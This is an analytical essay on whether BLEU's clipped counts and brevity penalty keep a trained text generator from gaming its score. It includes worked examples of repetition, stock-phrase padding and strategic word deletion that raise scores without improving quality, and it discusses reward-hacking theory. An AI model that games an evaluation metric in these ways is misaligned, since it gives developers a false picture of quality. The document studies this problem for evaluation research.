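# Clipped n-gram counts and the brevity penalty: do BLEU's guards stop a text generator from gaming its score?

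## BLEU as a stand-in for human judgement, and the argument to be tested

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", scores machine translation by comparing a system's output with human translations of the same text. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the two share more words and longer runs of words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced it at IBM in 2002, in *BLEU*, and it became the field's standard score. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU and 74.3% relied on it alone, with no other score and no human evaluation. Among the papers from 2019 and 2020, 82.1% relied on it alone, although researchers had by then proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better.

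The formula has two guards against easy ways to get a high score. One limits the credit for repeated words, and the other lowers the score of output that is shorter than the human translation. These guards may well be good enough for measuring ordinary translation systems. It is harder to say whether they are good enough when someone trains a text generator to raise its BLEU score.

### Why IBM wanted an automatic score

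In 2001 the alternative to BLEU was to pay people to read translations. Papineni and colleagues complained that this took weeks or months and that nobody could reuse the labour for the next system. Developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes helped. With BLEU, translators write the comparison texts once, and scoring another system then takes seconds. In *Bleu*, the IBM report that preceded the published paper, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001) presented the method as an apprentice or understudy to human judges, who remained the real standard.

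DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, had the standards institute NIST build a scoring tool from IBM's method. Doddington (2002) reported in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* that the tool soon became the primary measure for DARPA's translation research.

### The parts of the formula

A *candidate* is the text being evaluated, usually a system's translation of one sentence. A *reference* is a trusted translation of the same sentence, usually by a person, and there can be several. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words.

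If the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and a system outputs the candidate "the cat is on top", four of the candidate's five words occur in the reference. *Precision* is the share of the candidate's words that match the reference, here 4/5. *Recall* is the share of the reference's words that the candidate recovers, here 4/6, or 2/3. A system lowers its precision by adding wrong words and its recall by leaving out right ones.

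The same count works for longer runs. The candidate has four two-word runs, of which three match, since "on top" does not. It has three three-word runs, of which two match, and two four-word runs, of which one matches. The four precisions are therefore 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. BLEU is their geometric mean (multiply the four, then take the fourth root) times a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

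In the example the product is 1/5 and its fourth root is about 0.67. The candidate is one word shorter than the reference, which makes the brevity penalty about 0.82, so BLEU is about 0.55. The precisions in the formula are *modified* precisions. If a candidate repeats an n-gram more often than any single reference does, the extra copies don't count as matches. "The cat is on top" repeats no word, so this cap has no effect here.

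The single-sentence figure is only an illustration. As first defined, BLEU adds up matches and lengths over a whole test set before computing a score, and Papineni and colleagues wrote that it needs to agree with human judgement only on average over such a set. They chose the geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as the runs of words get longer. They stopped at four words because that gave the best correlation with their English-speaking judges, though three and five did about as well. Single-word matches were meant to measure adequacy, or whether the right content came across, and longer matches to measure fluency. The geometric mean also gives a score of zero to any candidate without a matching four-word run, which can easily happen with one sentence but almost never happens over hundreds.

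BLEU uses precision and not recall because there can be several references. Suppose three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recovers more of their words than "I always do", but it is plainly worse. The brevity penalty partly makes up for the lack of recall by lowering the scores of candidates that are too short. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, called the penalty "a stop-gap measure" for this reason.

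A text generator can inflate its precision by outputting only words that are almost sure to match, either by producing very few of them or by repeating them. BLEU's inventors knew this. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) wrote in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* that modified precision "counters against cheating" by repetition. In *Machine Translation Evaluation*, a short summary from the same period, Papineni likened the brevity penalty to "a cheating detector". Doddington was already writing about "gaming" the score.

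### The 2002 validation

The evidence that BLEU could stand in for human judges came from 40 Chinese news stories, about 500 sentences in all. Papineni and colleagues compared five English translations of these stories. Three came from commercial translation programs (S1 to S3) and two from people. H1 was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English, and H2 was a native speaker of English. Two professional translations served as references.

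| | S1 | S2 | S3 | H1 | H2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.0527 | 0.0829 | 0.0930 | 0.1934 | 0.2571 |

Even the best score is far below 1, because two competent people rarely translate a sentence in the same words. Adding references raises the score. One human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four.

Two groups of ten judges then rated all five versions of 50 randomly chosen sentences, 250 translations in total, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One group were native English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency. The other group were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for some years. None of the judges was a professional translator. Papineni and colleagues printed the scale in the 2001 report, and its wording came from a US government description of writing skill. A 5 meant writing like a well-educated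 native, and none of the five descriptions mentions faithfulness to the source.

The English speakers ranked the five systems in the same order as BLEU. They rated S2 above S1 by 0.326 points and S3 above S2 by 0.114. The bilingual judges also preferred S3 to S2 but could not reliably distinguish the two human translators. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' average ratings and 0.96 with the bilingual judges'.

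A correlation of 0.99 from five points deserves some caution. About half of the BLEU range lies between the best program and the weaker human, and two clusters that far apart will produce a high correlation almost regardless of how BLEU and human scores relate within each cluster. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) shows this effect on 22 English–German systems. Whenever a random sample of ten included the most extreme outlier, every metric it studied had a correlation above 0.97 with human scores. Doddington found that BLEU tracked human ratings well among commercial programs but much less well among professional translators.

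However, BLEU ranked S2 and S3 correctly even though they were only 0.01 apart, which clustering cannot explain. Tests on Arabic, French and Spanish gave correlations between 0.94 and 0.99, each again from five or six systems with at least one human among them. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter's 2018 survey of 284 correlations from 34 papers, is the broadest check. Most of the correlations for comparing whole translation systems were 0.70 or higher, but those for judging individual texts were poor. Correlations also varied widely. For German-to-English news translation, the annual WMT evaluations reported 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. Reiter compared BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as viral load, which is used to judge an AIDS drug in place of whether patients live longer.

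The more important limit for the question of gaming is that nobody had built any of the five systems to score well on BLEU. The programs were commercial products, the people were translating as usual, and the score was new. The study therefore supports only the claim that, among texts not produced to raise the score, better ones tend to share more n-grams with the references.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this distinction. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal on the behaviour of some "base policy", meaning behaviour before anyone optimises the measure. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy serves the true goal less well than the base policy did. One of the paper's examples is average vehicle speed, which correlates with good traffic flow when humans drive normally. In simulation, the correlation broke down once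 a learning algorithm controlled some of the cars and optimised for speed. The 2002 study established that BLEU was a proxy in this sense, but it could not have shown how BLEU behaves under optimisation because nothing in the study was optimised for BLEU.

### Three strengths of optimisation

The mildest kind is selection by developers, who try an idea for a better system and keep it if BLEU goes up. IBM intended BLEU to be used this way. The ideas come from people who want better translations, and they use the score only to choose among those ideas, so somebody has to think of an absurd way to raise it before it can be selected. Selection still adds up to real pressure across a field in which three out of four papers check only BLEU.

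*Tuning* is stronger. Statistical translation systems of the 2000s rated each possible translation by a weighted sum of features, such as how probable its phrases were as translations and how natural the English was. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008) describes the usual method of setting those weights, which is to optimise an automatic score directly. There were few weights to set, for example 14 for Chinese to English and 16 for Arabic to English in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010). An optimiser with so few weights can change how the system ranks translations it could already build, but it cannot invent phrases.

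Cer and colleagues warned that some metrics might be open to "systematic exploitation by the training algorithm", and then had people judge systems tuned on different metrics. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a candidate into a reference, correlated better with human judgement than BLEU did. Yet the judges tended to prefer systems tuned on BLEU, or on its NIST variant, to systems tuned on scores such as TER. A score's agreement with people on existing output is therefore a poor guide to how well it works as a tuning target.

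Callison-Burch and colleagues analysed a case less favourable to BLEU, NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems. Six of the seven entries were automatic, and most of those had weights tuned on BLEU. In the seventh, English speakers chose among machine translations of phrases and edited the result. Human judges ranked that entry first, but it came sixth by BLEU score. BLEU explained 87% of the variance in adequacy ratings when that entry was excluded and 14% when it was included. The data are consistent with tuning having raised the other entries' scores beyond their quality, but also with BLEU undervaluing good paraphrase.

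The strongest kind is training a whole generator on the score, which adjusts every parameter of a neural network to raise it. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the practice to about 2016, when researchers began to use overlap scores as rewards in reinforcement learning for translation, and soon afterwards for image captions and summaries. A neural generator can in principle produce any sequence of words, including a bad text with a high score if one exists.

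*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of goal-directed agents, makes the general point that a proxy may show no breakdown under weak optimisation and then fail, with little warning, once the optimisation is strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases.

### The argument under test

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. This is Goodhart's law, better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

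Gaming BLEU means raising the score without improving quality as people judge it. How serious the problem gets depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus random error. Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed, but it can become strong when they have heavier tails, which make extreme errors more common. For BLEU, an extreme error would be a terrible text with an excellent score. Clipping and the brevity penalty are meant to prevent the most obvious such cases.

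Someone who trusts the guards could argue as follows:

1. Repetitive and very short outputs score low.
2. No other cheap, bad outputs score high.
3. The score used in training keeps both guards intact.

Therefore, a generator trained on the score must improve its text.

Anyone can check from BLEU's formula that repetition and brevity score low. But the guards may not stay intact in training, depending on how people implemented the score. Each case needs checking because BLEU is defined over a whole test set, while most training methods need a score for each output.

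The argument depends mostly on the claim that no other easily produced, bad outputs score high. This claim covers every possible sequence of words, so one counterexample refutes it. There are also general reasons to doubt it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that when a system may adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures, only trivial proxies are unhackable. When the choice is among a finite set of behaviours, non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist. This gives some reassurance to developers choosing between a few systems, but very little to anyone training a generator. The results do not establish how much damage hacking would do or whether a given optimiser would hack the proxy.

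Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion "must improve" is too strong. Papineni and colleagues noted that a system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower on longer n-grams if the references all use "economy of East Asia". A generator that learns the references' wording raises its score without improving its text. The argument would also need the premise that a higher score means a better text even among decent outputs.

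There are three separate questions here: whether a bad output can score well, whether an optimiser finds such outputs, and whether readers think the optimised text is better. Calculating scores by hand can answer the first, but the other two require training runs and human readers. Even if a bad, high-scoring text exists, an optimiser may never reach it, because training starts from fluent language and stays near it. A generator may also avoid every known exploit without readers noticing any improvement.

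For the same reason, failing to find exploits does not show that none exist. A training run that ends in sensible text is evidence about one optimiser, one starting point and one amount of training. A longer run or a better search method could still find an exploit.

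## Clipped counts: what repetition earns

The claim that repetitive output scores low rests on one rule. For every distinct n-gram in the candidate, BLEU compares how often it occurs there with the most times it occurs in any single reference, and takes the smaller number:

clipped count = min(count in the candidate, largest count in any single reference)

The modified precision for runs of n words is the sum of these clipped counts divided by the number of n-word runs in the candidate, surplus copies included:

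pₙ = (sum of clipped counts) / (number of n-word runs in the candidate)

On a test set of many sentences, BLEU clips each sentence's counts against that sentence's own references before adding them up.

Papineni and colleagues introduced the rule because translation systems "can overgenerate" reasonable words. In their example, the candidate is the word "the" repeated seven times, and the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in a reference, so its ordinary precision is 7/7. But "the" occurs at most twice in either reference, so the cap is 2 and the modified precision is 2/7. None of the candidate's six two-word sequences matches, because neither reference contains "the the".

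An eighth "the" would lower the modified precision from 2/7 to 2/8. A copy beyond the cap adds nothing to the numerator and one to the denominator, as a wrong word does. It usually also adds unmatched two-, three- and four-word sequences, so all four precisions fall. In a test set with 10,000 words of output, one surplus word lowers the score by only about 0.01%. If the output is shorter than the reference, the extra word can even raise the score by reducing the brevity penalty.

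This example shows how clipping works but not why BLEU needs it. Seven copies of "the" would score zero on BLEU even without clipping, because none of the longer n-grams match the reference. Clipping matters more when a candidate repeats whole phrases.

### Repeating a phrase

In their other 2002 paper, Papineni and colleagues described the cheat they had in mind as repeating a phrase from the reference until the output reaches the expected length. For the simplest case to calculate, suppose the only reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the candidate is that sentence written twice.

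| Length of run | Precision without clipping | Precision with clipping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 12/12 | 6/12 |
| 2 words | 10/11 | 5/11 |
| 3 words | 8/10 | 4/10 |
| 4 words | 6/9 | 3/9 |
| Geometric mean | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The candidate is longer than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the BLEU score is the geometric mean of the precisions. Without clipping, only the n-grams that cross the join, such as "mat the", fail to match. Clipping halves every precision and therefore the score. With ten copies of the sentence, the score would be 0.74 without clipping and 0.07 with it. The unclipped score would never fall below 0.72, however many copies the candidate contained.

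The same thing happens when a candidate repeats a short, safe phrase to fill a long sentence. One of the references in the 2002 paper has 16 words and begins "It is a guide to action". A candidate that repeats "it is a guide" four times has the same length, and clipping lowers its score against this reference from 0.61 to 0.15.

### A limit on credit

Clipping limits how many times a repeated word can earn credit, but it doesn't penalize repetition itself. "The cat is on the mat" uses "the" twice and gets full credit for both if the reference also uses it twice. Papineni and colleagues wrote that their rule rewards using a word "as many times as warranted", and the references determine what is warranted. Clipping also adds no extra penalty for repeating a wrong word. If "dog" is in no reference, "dog dog dog" loses as much as three different wrong words would.

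Clipping also differs from recall, because it limits the credit for using a word too often but doesn't penalize using it too rarely. The candidate "the mat" has a single-word precision of 2/2 against "the cat is on the mat", although it contains only two of the six words. Turian, Shen and Melamed (2003), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation*, used one count of matches for both measures. They paired each candidate word with at most one reference word, then divided the number of pairs by the candidate's length for precision or by the reference's length for recall. Recall needs this limit too, because without it seven copies of "the" would have a recall of 7/6 against a six-word reference. Turian and colleagues called both measures "gameable" in isolation. A candidate that contains only "the" has perfect precision, and one that contains every word in the vocabulary has perfect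 recall.

### Long references and common phrases

The cap on a common word rises with the length of the reference. If a long reference contains "the" seven times, an output of seven copies of "the" has a single-word precision of 7/7, and only the longer n-grams and the brevity penalty lower its score. References of that length are not unusual. In the two news test sets that Turian and colleagues used, references averaged about 31 words, and the longest had 114.

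Clipping also doesn't remove matches on common longer n-grams that any two texts of the same kind would share. Turian and colleagues found that a measure based on single words ranked Chinese-to-English systems more accurately than BLEU did. They attributed this partly to common n-grams such as "of the" and "Xinhua News Agency".

The problem is worse in computer code, where unrelated programs share a lot of standard phrasing. CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU, deletes the most frequent n-grams of a collection before it computes the score. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce the inflated similarity that shared templates cause. CrystalBLEU usually deletes 500 n-grams, as it does in *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which compares language models that write driving scenarios for simulation. According to that study, CrystalBLEU's inventors showed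 that it separates equivalent programs from different ones better than BLEU does.

### Several references

With several references, BLEU caps the credit for an n-gram at its highest count in any one reference, not its total across them. Callison-Burch and colleagues illustrated this with four translations of a sentence about a man being flown to Miami. Each contains "to Miami" once, so a candidate gets credit for it only once. The cap for "to" is 3, because one translation uses the word three times.

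The system output in this example ends "to the American plane, which will to Miami, Florida". Counting punctuation marks as words, 15 of the output's 18 words match the references. Two of the misses, "when" and "taken", are in none of the references. The third is a comma, which clipping excludes because the output has two and no reference has more than one. Losing that match lowers the BLEU score of this rather poor translation by about 1.6%.

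The cap applies to each n-gram separately, so a candidate can take different words from different references. Callison-Burch and colleagues noted that a candidate could get credit for both "carry" and "take" even though they translate the same source word, and that this becomes more likely with more references. "I always invariably perpetually do" has a single-word precision of 5/5 against three references that each use one of its adverbs. The problem shows up only in longer runs, where two of the four two-word runs match and none of the three-word runs do.

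Clipping denies credit for repeating the same words, but with a second reference a candidate can earn credit for repeating the same content in different words, even when longer n-grams are counted. For example, joining the two original references gives the candidate "the cat is on the mat there is a cat on the mat". With only the first reference available, this scores 0.38, slightly less than the 0.42 for repeating the first sentence exactly. With both references, its precisions are 8/13, 9/12, 8/11 and 7/10, and its score rises to 0.70, while exact repetition still scores 0.42.

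When there are several references, Turian and colleagues instead limit the total number of matches to the average reference length. The single-word version of their rule gives "I always invariably perpetually do" a precision of 3/5, which seems more sensible than BLEU's 5/5. However, the rule matches words as if the references were one long text. Each "do" in the candidate "do do do" can therefore match the "do" in a different reference, which gives a precision of 3/3, compared with 1/3 under BLEU's cap.

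### Stock phrases across a test set

BLEU clips counts within each sentence, so it doesn't limit a phrase that a system uses once in every output. In *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of repetition by counting the summaries that shared a run of at least four words with another summary from the same source. For a collection of BBC news articles, 60% of human-written summaries did, compared with between 70% and 85% of summaries from three neural models. On Reddit posts, the models repeated themselves about as much as people did. In one test, 1,086 of 6,440 summaries contained the phrase "however, there is insufficient evidence to", including one about simulations in particle physics.

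The numbers are more extreme for reviews of medical evidence. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, found seven-word runs that appeared in up to 70% of the generated summaries, far above the human rate. Such phrases can state the finding, such as insufficient evidence to support a treatment, so a misplaced one misinforms the reader. They also found that ROUGE, a family of overlap scores for summaries, was a poor guide to quality. The system that ranked second on ROUGE came last when people compared summaries in pairs, although the study did not trace this disagreement to stock phrases.

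These models had learned from human-written summaries and not from an overlap reward, so their repetition isn't evidence of gaming. But a stock phrase could raise a BLEU score, and we can roughly calculate how common it would have to be. *BLEU Deconstructed* (Song, Cohn and Specia, 2013) reported precisions of 0.476, 0.169, 0.082 and 0.039 for runs of one to four words, from a German-to-English system tuned on BLEU. Suppose that the system's outputs have 25 words each and that someone appends the same seven-word phrase to all of them. If the phrase occurs in a fraction q of the references, each output gains seven runs of each length, of which on average 7q, 6q, 5q and 4q match.

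If we count only matches of the whole phrase and the brevity penalty is 1, adding the phrase to every sentence raises the score once q, the share of sentences where it belongs, exceeds about 0.13. The threshold is so low because only 4% of four-word runs matched before the phrase was added, so even occasional matches raise four-word precision. A phrase that belongs in one sentence out of seven would therefore improve the score, although it would be wrong in the other six.

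### Clipping as an obstacle to optimisation

Song and colleagues objected to clipping because it makes a word's contribution to the score depend on the rest of the sentence. A statistical translation system builds a sentence piece by piece and has to compare unfinished sentences along the way. If every matching word added a fixed amount to the score, the system could keep a running total. With clipping, counting a "the" near the beginning may mean that a "the" near the end adds nothing.

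Leusch, Matusov and Ney (2008), in *Complexity of finding the BLEU-optimal hypothesis in a confusion network*, showed how hard this makes the search. A confusion network stores alternative translations as a row of positions, with a choice of words at each. They proved that finding the choices with the highest BLEU score is NP-hard, even if the score uses only runs of one and two words. No known algorithm can solve every large case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time.

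Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a network and depends on the cap. The references allow each word to count at most k times. For every variable x in the puzzle, one part of the network uses up all k copies of either "x" or "not x". The other part then has to satisfy the puzzle's conditions with the remaining words, so a perfect score is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. Leusch and colleagues found a fast algorithm for confusion networks when only single words are counted, but the problem is still NP-hard for more general word graphs.

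In practice, researchers often ignored clipping during the search. Sokolov, Wisniewski and Yvon, in *Computing Lattice BLEU Oracle Scores for Machine Translation*, developed methods that account for it. One of them finds the best sentence without clipping, reduces the reward for each word that the sentence uses too often, and searches again. These methods were fast and found high-scoring translations, but another method in the paper, which ignored clipping and looked at runs of up to four words, did very slightly better. Reinforcement learning can avoid the difficulty of accounting for clipping during the search, because it can compute the score after the output is complete.

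Song and colleagues tested BLEU without clipping. On 10,278 pairs of translated sentences, its agreement with human rankings fell only from 0.2116 to 0.2102, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For whole systems, the correlations with human rankings were identical to four decimal places with and without clipping in all six language directions.

Song and colleagues then tuned one German-to-English system on ordinary BLEU and another on BLEU without clipping. They expected the second system to game the score by overusing function words such as "the". But human judges preferred the system tuned with clipping in 29% of comparisons and the one tuned without it in 28%, and the outputs were equally long overall. They concluded that the longer n-grams were enough to prevent this overuse.

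Longer n-grams explain why strings of "the" score poorly, but they can't be the whole explanation, since the doubled sentence scores 0.83 without clipping. The system probably had little opportunity to repeat itself, because tuning changed only a few weights and a phrase-based system translates each part of the source sentence once. The experiment was also small, with 50 sentences and 143 usable rankings. It suggests that clipping made little difference to tuning in 2013, but a neural generator can repeat any phrase as often as that raises its score.

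The alternatives to BLEU that did best in these tests still clipped their counts. One replaced BLEU's geometric mean with an arithmetic mean, and judges preferred the system tuned on it to the BLEU-tuned system by 31% to 27%. The other, meant for scoring single sentences, was clipped single-word recall without a brevity penalty. It raised agreement with human rankings from 0.2116 to 0.2726, but it would be a risky training target because it doesn't penalize extra words. Song and colleagues did not tune a system on it, and they warned against designing a metric from existing evaluation data alone.

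Keeping the cap on counts doesn't stop a search from gaming BLEU either. In *Climbing Mount BLEU*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016) searched directly for translations with high BLEU scores, with clipping in place. The examples they printed were mostly scrambled pieces of the reference with little repetition.

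## The brevity penalty: what leaving words out earns

Clipping limits what a candidate can gain from extra words, but it has no effect on a candidate that leaves out every word that might be wrong. Papineni and colleagues illustrated this with the candidate "of the", scored against three references of 16, 18 and 16 words. Both words and the pair occur in a reference, so the one-word precision is 2/2 and the two-word precision is 1/1.

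To stop this from paying, BLEU multiplies the precisions by a brevity penalty, which depends only on the candidate's length c and the reference length r:

BP = 1 if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

For "of the" the nearest reference length is 16, so the penalty is exp(1 − 16/2) = exp(−7), or about 0.0009.

"Of the" has no BLEU score on its own because a two-word text has no three- or four-word runs. Without the penalty, though, a slightly longer fragment could get a perfect score. "Directions of the party", copied from the third reference, has four perfect precisions and would score 1, but the penalty lowers its score to 0.05. The table shows the scores of candidates that copy only the beginning of the first reference, which has 16 words. Every precision is 1, so each score equals the penalty.

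| Words copied | Share of the reference | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 12 | 75% | 0.72 |
| 15 | 94% | 0.94 |
| 16 | 100% | 1 |

Near full length, the penalty multiplies the score by roughly the share of words copied, so leaving out 1% of the text lowers the score by about 1%. The penalty gets much harsher as the text gets shorter. Very short output scores low no matter how precise it is, as the argument for trusting the guards assumes.

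### Why IBM penalised length

Papineni wrote in 2002 that the penalty "prevents cheating". Recall is the usual guard against leaving words out, but IBM's researchers thought it unsuitable when there are several references, because it would favour "I always invariably perpetually do" over "I always do". Working out first which words in the references express the same concept could avoid this, but they considered it too complicated. In their other 2002 paper, Papineni and colleagues called the penalty a "recall on length" and wrote that, together with clipped precision, it achieves the same effect very simply.

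BLEU's designers saw no need for a second penalty on long output, because surplus words already lower precision. For example, adding 20 words that match nothing to a perfect 20-word translation lowers its score from 1 to 0.48, while keeping only the first half of the translation lowers it to 0.37.

Neither guard uses the source text, so BLEU can detect that a candidate has fewer words than the reference but not which part of the source is missing.

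### Deleting and padding

The incentives are easiest to see in natural logarithms, where the score becomes a sum:

log BLEU = min(1 − r/c, 0) + average of the four log precisions

Suppose the reference has 20 words and the candidate ends in some words that match nothing, but has at least one matching n-gram of each length from one to four. If the counts are unsmoothed, deleting the last word removes one unmatched n-gram of each length and leaves the matches unchanged. The average log precision rises by ¼ × ln(c/(c − 4)), where c is the candidate's length before the deletion. If the candidate is no longer than the reference, the deletion also increases the brevity penalty, which works against this gain.

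| Length before and after | Gain from precision | Loss from penalty | Net change in log BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 to 20 | 0.053 | 0 | +0.053 |
| 20 to 19 | 0.056 | 0.053 | +0.003 |
| 19 to 18 | 0.059 | 0.058 | +0.001 |
| 18 to 17 | 0.063 | 0.065 | −0.003 |
| 17 to 16 | 0.067 | 0.074 | −0.006 |
| 16 to 15 | 0.072 | 0.083 | −0.011 |

(The entries are rounded separately. A change of 0.01 in log BLEU is a change of about 1% in the score.)

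Deleting a useless word raises the score by about 5% while the text is longer than the reference. Once the text is down to the reference length of 20 words, the next two deletions raise the score very little, and the third lowers it. The best length is therefore 18 words. It falls below 20 because a 20-word text has only 17 four-word runs, so removing a bad one affects the score more. If BLEU used only single words, the best length would be exactly 20.

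The same table, read from the bottom up, shows the effect of padding. Adding a useless word to a 15-word candidate raises log BLEU by 0.011, and adding two more still helps. The penalty keeps the candidate's length close to the reference's, but it doesn't depend on which words the candidate contains.

Adding whole phrases can raise the score in the same way. In the earlier example, a stock phrase added to every output had to belong in about 13% of the sentences to raise BLEU, assuming a brevity penalty of 1. But if every output has 25 words and every reference has 32, a system can raise BLEU by about 2% by appending the same seven meaningless words to every output.

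Padding still raises BLEU less than adding correct words does. If the 15 words are the correct beginning of the reference, adding the correct next word raises log BLEU by 0.083, about seven times as much as adding a useless word. Padding is worthwhile only when the output is shorter than the reference and the generator has no good guess about the right words.

Tuned systems end up close to the reference length. In the tuning experiment by Song and colleagues, BLEU and its four variants all kept the brevity penalty. The system had a weight for the number of words, so the optimiser could control length fairly directly. On new text, the five outputs had length ratios between 0.991 and 1.007. This fits the calculation but doesn't prove that the penalty was the cause, because ordinary systems may also come close to a ratio of 1.

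### Which reference length counts

With several references, r could mean several things. IBM used the length closest to the candidate's. If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words, a 12-word candidate pays no penalty, because Papineni and colleagues wanted a candidate as long as any of the references to be safe. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, compared this definition with two others, the shortest reference length and the average. For the same three references, the penalties are:

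| Candidate length | Closest | Shortest | Average (14.67) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the brevity penalty uses the closest reference length, a candidate can escape it by getting shorter. The first 14 words of the 17-word reference score 0.93, since the nearest reference length is 15. Removing one more correct word makes 12 the nearest length, so the score rises to 1.

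Using the shortest reference length penalizes omission the least, and adding references can lower that length but never raise it. A single short reference reduces the length every candidate needs to avoid the penalty, and a candidate can still copy its words from the other references. The first 12 words of the 17-word reference score a perfect 1 under either the shortest or the closest length, although almost a third of the sentence is missing.

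If the brevity penalty uses the average reference length, an exact copy of a human translation can lose points for being shorter than average. A candidate identical to the 12-word reference scores 0.801, and adding a meaningless word at the end raises the score to 0.802.

The choice of reference length also depended on the software. According to the version history of *mteval-v13a.pl*, a scoring script descended from IBM's original program, earlier versions used the shortest length. Version 13 uses the closest length by default, or the shorter if two are equally close. Chiang and colleagues wrote that the shortest length was the most common definition at the time of their study, so many published scores came from a more lenient penalty than the one in the 2002 paper.

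The good translation in that paper shows what this leniency allows. It has 18 words and ends "ensures that the military always obeys the commands of the party". "Obeys" is its only word that appears in none of the three references, which have 16, 18 and 16 words. The candidate scores 0.505, and deleting "obeys" raises the score to 0.537, although the clause loses its verb. Deleting "which", the word before "ensures", raises it again to 0.566, still without a penalty because the closest reference length is now 16. Deleting "always" as well triggers the penalty, and the score drops slightly to 0.560. The first two deletions also raise the score if the penalty uses the shortest or average reference length.

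"Obeys" is a good translation here, but BLEU gives no credit for a word that fails to match, whether it is nonsense or a synonym that none of the translators chose. Deleting such words may remove an error or part of the meaning.

### The softer NIST penalty

NIST's own metric, a variant of BLEU, has a different penalty. NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001), a set of slides, described it as "gentler". In the version that Doddington published, the factor is 1 for output at least as long as the average reference. For shorter output it is:

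exp(−β × ln²(c/r))

Here r is the average reference length. Doddington chose β (about 4.22) so that the factor is 0.5 when the output is two-thirds of that length. He wanted small variations in length to affect the score less, while keeping the penalty's original purpose, "to help prevent gaming the evaluation measure".

| Length ratio | BLEU penalty | NIST penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
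| 90% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 67% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The NIST penalty is gentler than BLEU's only for output that is slightly short. Below about 76% of the reference length, it is harsher. It multiplies the score for "of the" by about 6 in a billion, compared with 0.0009 for BLEU's.

The gentler part makes small omissions raise the score more. If BLEU's precisions were combined with the NIST penalty, deleting two useless words from the 20-word candidate would raise the score by about 7%, instead of 0.4%. The actual NIST metric partly offsets this by giving rarer n-grams more weight, so a candidate made up of safe, common words scores low. Doddington mentioned resistance to gaming as one advantage of these weights.

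At first NIST penalised long output too. According to the script's history, version 7 removed the penalty for translations longer than the average reference, in response to a meeting in January 2002.

### Is length a good enough substitute for recall?

Chiang and colleagues pointed out that the ratio c/r resembles recall with every output word counted as a match. Padding can therefore raise the score, even with words that match nothing and so would not increase real recall. They also noted that surplus words in one sentence can make up for missing words in another, and proposed a stricter penalty to prevent this.

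Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, argued that the brevity penalty "does not adequately compensate for the lack of recall". They compared several scores with human ratings of seven Chinese-to-English systems, using 920 sentences with four references each. The correlation with the ratings was 0.752 for single-word precision, 0.817 for BLEU, 0.941 for single-word recall, and 0.964 for METEOR, their own metric, which combines precision and recall with a penalty for scattered matches. The differences are large, but the comparison covered only seven systems.

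IBM objected that recall makes little sense over several references, and Banerjee and Lavie agreed that it is unclear when a candidate is matched against all of them at once. METEOR avoids the problem by scoring the candidate against each reference separately and keeping the best score. It gives "I always invariably perpetually do" about 0.80 and "I always do" 0.98, so the better translation scores higher. But a good translation no longer gets full credit for combining wording from different references. If only exact matches count, the 18-word "guide to action" candidate has 17 matching words under BLEU but 12 against its best single reference.

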